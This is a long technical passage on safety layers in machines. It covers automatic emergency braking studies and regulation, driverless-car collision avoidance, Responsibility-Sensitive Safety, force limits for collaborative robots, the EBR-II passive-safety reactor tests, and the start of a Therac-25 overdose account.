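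The designer has to choose how late each step should come. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so full braking must begin when the time to collision is v/2b. If b is 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.6 seconds at 22 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. Steering round an obstacle takes about the same time at any speed. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes √(4/5), or 0.9 seconds.

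In town, the system can wait until the driver can no longer swerve and a crash is almost certain. At 62 mph, it has to brake about 0.8 seconds before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits until then, the car will hit a stationary obstacle at about 43 mph.

Braking earlier causes more false activations. A system that checks the road ten times a second for 300 hours a year makes almost 11 million decisions. An error rate of one in ten million would still cause about one false activation a year, for a driver who may go years without needing the system. Designers can require three detections in a row, which removes most momentary errors, but the two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 62 mph travels 5.5 metres.

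Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, shows how hard this choice can be. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that BlueCruise's cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to limit false braking. In 2024, two cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, and both crashes were fatal. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that US accident investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both.

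### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The US Department of Transportation funds it, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses the data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states to produce a dataset of 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

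Police reports don't record how far each car had driven, so the researchers needed another measure of exposure. They used crashes in which someone else ran into the back of the car, on the assumption that a car's own AEB has no effect on these. Let S be the number of cars that struck the vehicle ahead and C the number that another vehicle struck from behind, with subscripts e for equipped cars and u for unequipped ones. The estimated effectiveness is

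1 − (S_e/C_e)/(S_u/C_u).

If unequipped cars struck others as often as they were struck, and equipped cars struck others half as often as they were struck, the estimated reduction would be 50%. A regression also adjusts for factors such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The right-hand column covers single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and people on devices such as scooters or wheelchairs.

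| Severity | Rear-end crashes, with AEB | Crashes with people outside vehicles, with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

Halving rear-end crashes is a large public benefit, but about half of the crashes that AEB is meant to prevent still happen. A robot vacuum's cliff sensor has to be more reliable than that to keep the vacuum from falling down stairs.

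The lower figure for the worst rear-end crashes may reflect high speeds and impaired drivers, according to PARTS. An earlier PARTS report on the same data, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that effectiveness rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. Effectiveness was lower in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and for drivers over 65, and it fell by roughly 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a 43% reduction for pickup trucks, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

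Several of these weaknesses correspond to particular premises. On a curve, the object straight ahead may be in another lane, which makes it harder for the sensors to identify the danger. On ice, the brakes can't produce the deceleration that the design assumes. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 rear-end crashes and found more equipped cars than expected in crashes on ice, snow and curved roads. Poor traction or sensor limitations may explain the results on slippery roads, according to the paper. The study compared shares of equipped cars rather than measuring effectiveness directly, so it identifies conditions to investigate but doesn't show how badly AEB performs in them.

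### What crash comparisons cannot show

The PARTS researchers knew which cars had left the factory with AEB, but not whether it was on or whether it braked before the crash. The estimates therefore describe the effect of buying an equipped car, not how often AEB works in an emergency. They also average over many designs, so they can't show whether a particular system performs poorly. For injury crashes, the method can't separate those that AEB prevented from those it made milder.

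The control crashes can also bias the estimate in AEB's favor. If AEB brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the police report adds one to C_e. The formula counts this as more exposure for equipped cars, which makes AEB look more effective. If spurious or abrupt braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be struck, an estimated reduction of 49.1% would correspond to a true reduction of about 46.6%.

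One check suggests that the error is small. NHTSA's *PARTS* describes an analysis that measured exposure by recorded mileage and estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. If false braking were causing many extra rear-end collisions, the crash-based figure should have been noticeably higher than the mileage-based one. But neither method counts false braking that didn't lead to a collision.

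### Pedestrians and darkness

Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 crashes involving 2017–2020 models. The study compared versions of the same vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB, and adjusted for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex. The equipped vehicles had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

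About 650 of the crashes had records detailed enough for closer analysis. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial lighting, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) notes that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions. Pedestrian AEB also had no effect where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

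Cicchino's 27% is about three times PARTS's 8.5% and well above the top of PARTS's confidence interval. One likely reason is that PARTS also counted cyclists and scooter riders, whom many systems were not built to detect. Cicchino's study also compared cars of the same model, whereas PARTS relied more on statistical adjustment. Cicchino's study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, used both crash rates per insured vehicle and a comparison with unrelated crashes, according to its abstract, so the result doesn't depend on a single measure of exposure.

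PARTS's January 2025 study had too few pedestrian crashes to test the effect of darkness. Its 2026 study, with 7,447 crashes, found no significant link between lighting and the share of equipped cars. This doesn't contradict Cicchino, because a small overall effect leaves little variation to detect, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure effectiveness.

Newer systems do better on test tracks. AAA, the American motoring association, drove cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the cars avoided the dummy in none of the night-time runs in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025. The latest round used 2024 and 2025 models, according to AAA's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Despite the large improvement, the cars still hit the dummy in two out of five night-time runs at a fairly low speed.

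The AAA tests also included high-visibility clothing like that worn by roadside workers. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. People wear these clothes so that human drivers can see them, but a detection program may not recognise the wearer.

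Adding another sensor doesn't always help. IIHS tested eight small SUVs in daylight and in the dark, and some with both a camera and radar did no better than those with cameras alone. The only one with radar and no camera performed about as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight.

Crossing traffic is also a problem for automatic emergency braking. AAA tested four 2026 models at simulated junctions. Automotive Fleet reports that all four avoided collisions in standardised scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Time to collision is much harder to calculate for a car that has just begun to turn than for one straight ahead.

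### When the car brakes for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be dangerous both when it fails to brake and when it brakes unnecessarily. An unnecessary stop delays a robot vacuum by a few seconds, but on a busy highway it can cause a crash. Making one kind of failure rarer tends to make the other more common.

NHTSA has opened several investigations into false braking. In 2019 it began examining more than 550,000 Nissan Rogues after hundreds of owners complained. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months. That month it also opened one into about 1.7 million Hondas, which it widened in 2024 to about 3 million vehicles.

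Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens. The Tesla figure amounts to one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but most drivers who experience false braking probably never report it, and publicity encourages others to do so. Drivers also can't easily tell which layer braked. Many of the Tesla complaints involved cars with driver assistance switched on, so the cruise control may have braked rather than the emergency system.

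The cause is clearer in a 2021 Tesla recall. After Tesla sent customers a new test version of its automated driving software, some cars began to give false collision warnings or brake suddenly. Tesla traced the fault to a communication failure between two chips, which made the neural networks that process video run inconsistently. The networks then produced incorrect estimates of other vehicles' speeds, and the emergency braking system responded to those estimates. Tesla recalled 11,704 vehicles and corrected the software remotely.

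In this case, an update to the upper controller disturbed the layer beneath it. Sha's protection condition rules this out, but it is hard to meet when both layers use the same perception system.

### The industry commitment and the federal standard

Carmakers adopted AEB in the United States through a voluntary agreement. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA that at least 95% of their light vehicles would have it, by 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and by 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS announced on 2 December, in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), that they had met the 2026 target.

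The agreement set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car approaching at 25 mph could therefore pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph. Slowing that much would remove 64% of the car's kinetic energy, which could prevent injuries. IIHS notes that many current systems perform much better than the agreement required.

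NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) traces the US standard, FMVSS 127, to a 2021 law in which Congress required every new passenger vehicle to warn the driver of an imminent collision and to brake if the driver doesn't. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The brakes must also activate automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, at up to 45 mph for pedestrians.

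The standard also includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These are sensible choices, since metal in the road and objects beside it can mislead radar. But two scenarios are too few to establish an error rate as low as one in millions of decisions.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The extension is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment after publication, although NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The 2029 date stays in force unless NHTSA adopts the change. A court challenge to the standard is on hold, according to the law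 firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected." The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. This alliance of safety groups and insurers argues that carmakers already had over five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The alliance also calls it "confounding" that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while delaying the requirement for ordinary cars.

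The 90% figure is a weak argument against NHTSA's reason, because a car can have AEB and still fail at 62 mph or in the dark. The stronger argument for keeping the deadline is that carmakers respond to pressure. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder test, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and trailers as targets, and it reports that manufacturers improved their systems in response. A later deadline removes some of that pressure. Axios reports that carmakers have also won a delay to tougher NHTSA safety ratings, which now take effect with 2027 models.

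NHTSA has a better case for allowing two more years if meeting the standard by 2029 would cause much more false braking, which could happen because cars have to brake earlier at high speed. Its announcement includes neither pass rates for the 2025 models nor a rate of false braking, so it is hard to say whether the extra time is justified.

### Separate layers in driverless cars

When software drives the car, the AEB designer can no longer assume that an attentive person will handle most emergencies. The driving software also checks for obstacles continuously, so AEB is useful mainly when it detects something the driving software has missed. If both rely on the same detection network, they will often miss the same things.

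The 2021 safety report from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, describes a collision-avoidance system separate from the main driving software. It monitors the road immediately ahead of and behind the car, and slows the car if the main software fails to detect or respond to an object. The car also has a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop, and a second braking system in case the first fails.

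These backups protect against different faults. A second set of brakes keeps the effect premise true after a hydraulic failure, but it does nothing if no computer commands a stop. The backup computer helps when the main one crashes, but it may not help if the main one is running normally and has misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow. Only the separate collision-avoidance system addresses that error. Waymo's report doesn't give figures for how often that system acts or how often it also misses an obstacle.

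Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, likewise describes a collision-avoidance system that runs in parallel with its main software and checks for obstacles in the vehicle's path. Driverless cars can also brake too readily. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. In 2025, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to update their software.

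A developer can also leave the carmaker's AEB running, although two systems that brake under different conditions may interfere with each other. Uber had switched off the factory system on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

AEB acts when a crash is almost certain. A different kind of layer keeps the car out of positions where another driver's sudden move could make a crash unavoidable. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. They wanted rules for safe driving that a computer could check, regardless of which method planned the car's route.

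Suppose a car travelling at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates at a_max throughout that time, and then brakes at only b_min. The rear car's total travel minus the front car's stopping distance gives the smallest safe gap:

d_min = max(0, v_rρ + ½a_maxρ² + (v_r + ρa_max)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max).

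If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that starts with a safe gap and follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided that car never brakes harder than b_max. The set of states with a safe gap is like the recoverable set in Simplex, but with another driver included. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where parked cars might hide a pedestrian.

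The safe gap depends heavily on the values put into the formula. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_max = 3 metres per second squared, b_min = 4 metres per second squared and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1, or about 62 metres. If b_min is also 8, meaning the rear car brakes as hard as the one in front, the gap shrinks to about 18 metres. Other drivers will keep moving into a 62-metre gap, but at 18 metres the rear car has to brake at the limit of its tyres whenever the driver ahead does.

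These settings can't be determined by mathematics alone, because they depend on how other people drive and how much risk the public will accept. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption such a model must include but doesn't specify their values.

Events can also be worse than the assumed worst case. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost instantly and the last term disappears. The rear car would then need about 101 metres, so even the cautious setting would not prevent a crash. A driver might treat such an event as rare enough to ignore, and limiting b_max in RSS has much the same effect.

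RSS changes the layer's guarantee from avoiding all collisions to avoiding those the car would be responsible for under the rules. If an oncoming driver swerves across the road, the car must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another, but RSS doesn't guarantee that it can. Supporters consider this the only honest guarantee on a road shared with people, since no car can be safe against every possible move by others. Critics object that it makes the guarantee easier to meet by narrowing the definition of harm, and that proving the other driver caused a crash does little for an injured passenger.

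RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If a car fails to detect a motorcycle, it will calculate a safe distance to the van beyond the motorcycle instead. RSS can therefore limit planning errors but not perception errors, so a developer who uses it still needs a second way of detecting obstacles.

### The brake when no driver is present

In an ordinary car, the driver can still brake with the pedal if AEB misses an obstacle, and usually also if the driver-assistance software crashes. In June 2026, NHTSA began a rulemaking to remove the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that humans are never meant to drive. The change was still a proposal at that point. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a change that "would eliminate" the requirement, although its headline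 suggests a final decision.

The proposal keeps the existing limits on stopping distance, which manufacturers would verify through other test procedures. Automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet all current requirements. Removing the brake pedal makes sense in a vehicle with no driver's seat, because nobody would be watching the road ready to brake, and a passenger who pressed the pedal by accident could cause a crash.

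But the stopping-distance rule covers only whether the car can stop when commanded. In a car with no brake pedal, the command has to come from the main driving software, a separate collision-avoidance layer or a person contacting the vehicle remotely. Some robotaxis also have a button that passengers can press to request that the car pull over. The driving software has to find somewhere to stop, so unlike a factory emergency stop, the button depends on the controller that the passenger may be trying to overrule.

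NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real traffic, and it can already investigate defects and oversee recalls. Until those requirements exist, developers largely decide how independent the second route to the brakes should be.

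## Physical limits compared with active protection

Engineers call a machine inherently safe when physical limits, such as low mass, speed or energy, prevent it from hurting anyone, so that no device has to act to protect people. A driverless car is heavy and fast, so it needs a dependable route to its brakes.

### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

The modern version of the idea comes from the chemical industry. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, set it out in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", three years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (2012), Kletz argued that companies should eliminate hazards where they can, instead of managing them with safety systems and procedures. A tank that holds one tonne of a poisonous liquid can't release ten, even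 if every valve and alarm fails. tce magazine's profile of Kletz, *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012), notes that his approach went against the thinking of the time, which centred on safety devices.

AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* lists four methods: keep less of the dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form, or simplify the plant. The idea is much older than the chemical industry. People who built a village on high ground didn't need a dike to keep the river out.

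ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, applies this preference in three steps. Designers first make the machine itself less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any risks that are left. According to ISO (2003), built-in measures come first because they are likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. *3-step Method*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, gives the same order for the 2010 edition, and ISO has kept the three steps in its draft revision. IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks* places limits on force and speed in the first step; reactive safety layers belong to the second.

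A physical limit makes three of the five premises unnecessary. It needs no sensor, because it applies whether or not anyone is nearby. It needs no escape action, because the machine never enters a state it has to escape. The upper controller can't override it, because a motor can't produce more force than its construction allows, whatever the software commands.

The other two premises still apply. Designers have to identify the harm, since a robot too weak to bruise anyone can still knock over a candle. The machine must also have the mass, speed and strength they assumed, and it won't if someone fits a stronger motor or loads it with bricks.

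Some limits that look physical are set in software. The Create 3's default speed cap is one, since a user can raise it by changing a setting. Raising a limit set by the gearing would require new parts.

### The energy of two robots

A moving body carries kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second carries 0.18 joules. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second carries 67.5 joules, or 375 times as much. The humanoid is 15 times as heavy, but its speed matters more because moving five times as fast multiplies the energy by 25. A 5-kilogram weight would have to fall 1.4 metres to land with the humanoid's energy, but less than 4 millimetres to land with the vacuum's.

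The average force in a collision is the energy divided by the distance over which the bodies give way. If the vacuum's bumper and the ankle it hits give way by a total of 1 centimetre, the force is 18 newtons, about the weight of 1.8 kilograms. The motors keep pushing after that, but the wheels slip at about 20 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5. The first contact is therefore mild enough that the robot can safely use the collision as its signal to turn away.

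The same calculation for the humanoid gives 6,750 newtons, or 675 newtons even with 10 centimetres of padding. A bumper would register the collision only after much of the harm had happened. The humanoid therefore has to detect people before it touches them, so its safety again depends on the sensing premise and on stopping in time.

Low speed doesn't protect against falls either. Even from a standstill, the humanoid releases about 470 joules, seven times its walking energy, if it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. The vacuum would hit the floor with 98 joules if it drove off a landing 2.5 metres high. So although it is inherently safe when it bumps into an ankle, it still needs its cliff sensors at the top of the stairs.

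### Force and pressure limits for shared workspaces

Factories increasingly use robot arms that work beside people without a fence. The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on how hard such a robot may press on or strike each of 29 places on the body. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this specification.

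IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that the limits distinguish between two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a hand or other body part so that it can't move away. In transient contact, the robot knocks the body part aside. Pressure limits matter most for edges and tools, and force limits matter most for broad surfaces such as a padded arm.

The clamping limits come partly from experiments at the University of Mainz, completed in 2014. Researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, according to DGUV. They pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against each of the 29 places with steadily increasing force, and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Pain is a cautious threshold because it usually begins before injury, and researchers can measure it without injuring volunteers.

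A slow plunger models clamping reasonably well, but not a blow. The original impact limits came from surveys of published research, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, later tested impacts by hitting volunteers with a pendulum. DGUV (2019) reports that the researchers raised the load until each person felt slight pain, and that they had collected enough data to set verified limits for every type of load and part of the body. Even so, Fraunhofer IFF's 2019 slides list impacts to the head and neck as not allowed.

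The pressure at which people begin to feel pain varies widely. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain at one point on the body began anywhere between 6 and 127 newtons per square centimetre. A limit set at the average of 42 would have hurt more than half of the participants, and sparing 95% of them would have required a limit of about 7.

KAN (2014), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, raised a more basic objection. It wanted standards to classify injuries by the physical stress on the body instead of the pain it causes. But the study it described found no single physical quantity that could serve as a general limit, and for many kinds of stress the decisive quantities were unknown. The limits are therefore useful for the particular kinds of contact they were measured for, but they don't amount to a general theory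 of what is harmless.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers can treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If a robot with moving mass m_R hits a body part with mass m_H at speed v, the energy that compresses the spring is ½μv², where

μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

Setting this equal to the spring's energy at maximum compression, F²/2k, gives

v = F/√(μk).

Suppose the force limit F is 200 newtons, the stiffness k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m_H is 40 kilograms. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then travel at up to 0.45 metres per second. If it picks up a 10-kilogram load, the speed limit drops to 0.35 metres per second. Padding that cut the stiffness to a quarter would double both speed limits.

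With the same figures, a 60-kilogram humanoid would be limited to 0.26 metres per second, slower than the vacuum cleaner. This calculation treats the humanoid as one rigid block, and flexible joints would let it move somewhat faster. But it would have to be much softer or lighter to walk at normal speed within the limit.

A manufacturer can meet a standard's force limit physically, by fitting motors too weak to exceed it, or actively, by using a strong arm that stops when its sensors detect contact. The strong arm depends on its sensors, electronics and brakes, so it needs a reactive safety layer. The 2025 standard sorts robots into two classes when it sets requirements for safety electronics. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the standard includes a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert. An engineer can use such a test to check the limit on the machine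 itself without relying on a claim about its software.

The standard also doesn't cover many of the robots the public will encounter, because Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots. The Mainz volunteers included no children and nobody over 66.

### The EBR-II reactor tests

Physical limits can also protect a nuclear reactor, which is far more dangerous than a robot. On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory ran two tests on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small reactor in Idaho. They cut off its cooling at full power and let it reduce its own power without a scram, the emergency shutdown that rapidly inserts the control rods.

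EBR-II had metal fuel and sat in a pool of liquid sodium. Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002) explains why heat slowed the chain reaction. As the core warmed, the fuel expanded and its atoms moved further apart, so neutrons hit fewer of them. The surrounding sodium and steel also expanded and let more neutrons escape. The sodium normally ran at about 500 °C and boiled at about 900 °C, so it could warm a lot before boiling.

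In the first test, the reactor was running at 60 megawatts, with sodium entering the core at 344 °C. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) reports that the engineers switched off the control rod drives, bypassed the normal scram for loss of flow, and cut power to the main pumps. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. No person or automatic system intervened until the test was over.

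Core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell, as Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*. Within ten minutes they were close to normal. In *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) report that they had predicted a maximum of 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty, for the metal tubes around the fuel. The sodium temperatures they measured agreed well with their predictions. Because the usual limit for the fuel was 715 °C, they had first tested samples in a furnace to establish that the fuel could survive a short time above that limit. Argonne National Laboratory's *EBR-II Transient Test Database* reports no sign of fuel failure.

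In the second test, the core's own pumps kept running, but the engineers stopped the secondary sodium loop that carried heat away to the steam plant. The sodium entering the core warmed by 42 to 45 °C, and fission almost stopped. The temperature at the top of the core fell from the start. The normal scrams stayed connected this time, but the reactor never got hot enough to trigger them.

A simple balance from Chang and colleagues explains both results. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away, and it is zero when power is steady. Between two steady states with the control rods fixed,

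A·ΔP + B·Δ(P/F) + C·ΔT = 0,

where P is the power and F the coolant flow, both as fractions of their full values, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The coefficients A, B and C are all negative, so a rise in any of these quantities slows the reaction.

In the second test, F stayed at 1 while P fell from 1 to 0, so the temperature had to rise by (A + B)/C. Chang and colleagues put A + B at −0.275 and C at −0.007 per degree, in units of reactivity. This gives a rise of 39 °C, close to the measured value.

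In the first test, F fell to a small fraction of its normal value. If T stays the same, the equation implies that P/F settles at no more than 1 + A/B times its original value. The sodium's temperature rise across the core is roughly proportional to P/F. Planchon and colleagues attribute at least 85% of A + B to B, so A/B is at most 0.18, and the core ends up only slightly hotter.

This depends on the fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel, which most commercial reactors use, runs much hotter inside, so it cools a long way as its power falls. This cooling adds reactivity that works against the shutdown. A is therefore larger for oxide fuel, and if A equalled B, the temperature rise across the core could double.

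The reactor's physics could compensate for lost cooling, but not for every command from a faulty upper controller. Planchon and colleagues found that withdrawing a control rod could "easily overpower" the natural feedback, and they switched off the rod drives partly for this reason. Their analysis supports a narrower conclusion than the one the Los Angeles Times (1986) attributed to the researchers, that the design made a meltdown impossible.

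Chang and colleagues proposed a physical remedy of building control rods with too little effect to raise the power to an unsafe level. Operators would regulate power mainly through coolant flow. Passive protection against rod withdrawal was still unproven, though, and the scheme had its own hazard. The reactor could overheat if a faulty controller ran the secondary pump too fast at low power and a protective trip also failed.

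The pumps also mattered, because Planchon and colleagues had upgraded their controls so that energy stored in spinning machinery kept the sodium moving for those 95 seconds. If the pumps had stopped much faster during the high-power tests, only a scram could have kept temperatures within limits. The engineers therefore kept a special automatic scram, triggered by temperatures inside the core, but never needed it during the tests.

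### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback of physical limits is that they make a machine less useful. At 0.26 metres per second, the humanoid would take more than six minutes to cross a 100-metre warehouse, compared with just over one minute at normal walking speed. Limiting a robot's strength until it can't hurt anyone also leaves it too weak to lift a patient out of bed. A fighter jet has to be heavy and fast, so its designers can't limit its kinetic energy instead of using Auto GCAS.

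Some hazards are necessary for the task. If a kitchen robot presses a knife down with 20 newtons over 1 square millimetre, the pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, almost 50 times the average pain threshold quoted above. A blunter knife would be safer but wouldn't cut. Removing one hazard can also introduce another. EBR-II's sodium coolant didn't need the high pressure that keeps water liquid in most reactors, but sodium is dangerous in contact with air or water.

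No design can switch off a reactor's decay heat either, because radioactive material in the core keeps releasing energy after the chain reaction stops. Sumner and Wei calculate that in an earlier EBR-II test, in which the rods did go in, decay heat was still 0.63 megawatts after 15 minutes, about 1% of the starting power.

### Combining limits with active layers

Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* contrasts inherent safety with "bolt-on" protection that "can and does fail". That risk of failure is a good reason to try physical limits first, but not to leave out the active layer when a hazard remains. Planchon and colleagues suggested using a reactor's natural feedback as the main protection and a much simpler scram system as the backup. The two would have few failures in common, since a broken sensor doesn't stop the thermal expansion of metal that contributes to the feedback.

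Physical limits also make the active layer's job easier. The braking car in the Simplex example needed 11 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it were limited to 5 metres per second, it would need only 3 metres, so it could still stop in time if its sensors detected the obstacle much later. If they missed the obstacle, the car would hit it with a quarter of the energy.

Designers can lose this benefit by using a better sensor to justify a faster machine. A humanoid that walks quickly in an empty aisle and slows down near people may be a sensible compromise, but its low speed is an active protection, which fails if the robot doesn't notice someone. Gearing that limited the humanoid to 0.75 metres per second would still help in that case, because the robot would hit them with 17 joules instead of 67.5.

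## Removing, disabling and bypassing safety layers

A safety layer made of sensors and software is easier to remove or disable than gearing that limits a robot's speed, which keeps working until someone replaces it. A manufacturer can leave the layer out of the next model, an engineer can switch it off because it interferes with other functions, a worker can bypass a safety switch that slows the job down, and an intruder can rewrite the layer's program. In all these cases, the assumption that the layer can always override the controller fails, even if someone checked the layer carefully beforehand.

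### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner based on lawsuits and regulators' files, reports that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine without most of the hardware that protected patients on earlier models.

The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam before it entered the patient directly. For deeper tissue, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved either the magnets or the target and filter into the beam's path. In a third position, it held a mirror for aligning the patient with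 ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the beam came on at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, it could burn through the patient.

AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the interlocks that had protected patients without one. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and prevented the beam from turning on if something was wrong. Mechanical interlocks provided further protection.

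AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks from its earlier machines. Software both positioned the turntable and checked its position, so the upper controller and much of the safety layer were the same program. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining how it got that number.

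### How a quick correction caused an overdose

Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, and both followed the same sequence:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, the more common treatment, when the patient needed "e" for electrons, and moved to the bottom of the screen.
2. One part of the program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
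3. The operator noticed the mistake, went back up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
4. The program should have checked for changes throughout this time. A coding error cleared the flag for that check after the first short delay, so the program missed the correction.
5. Another part of the program did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
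6. The screen showed an electron treatment and the message "beam ready", while the beam settings were still those for X-rays. No part of the program compared the two.

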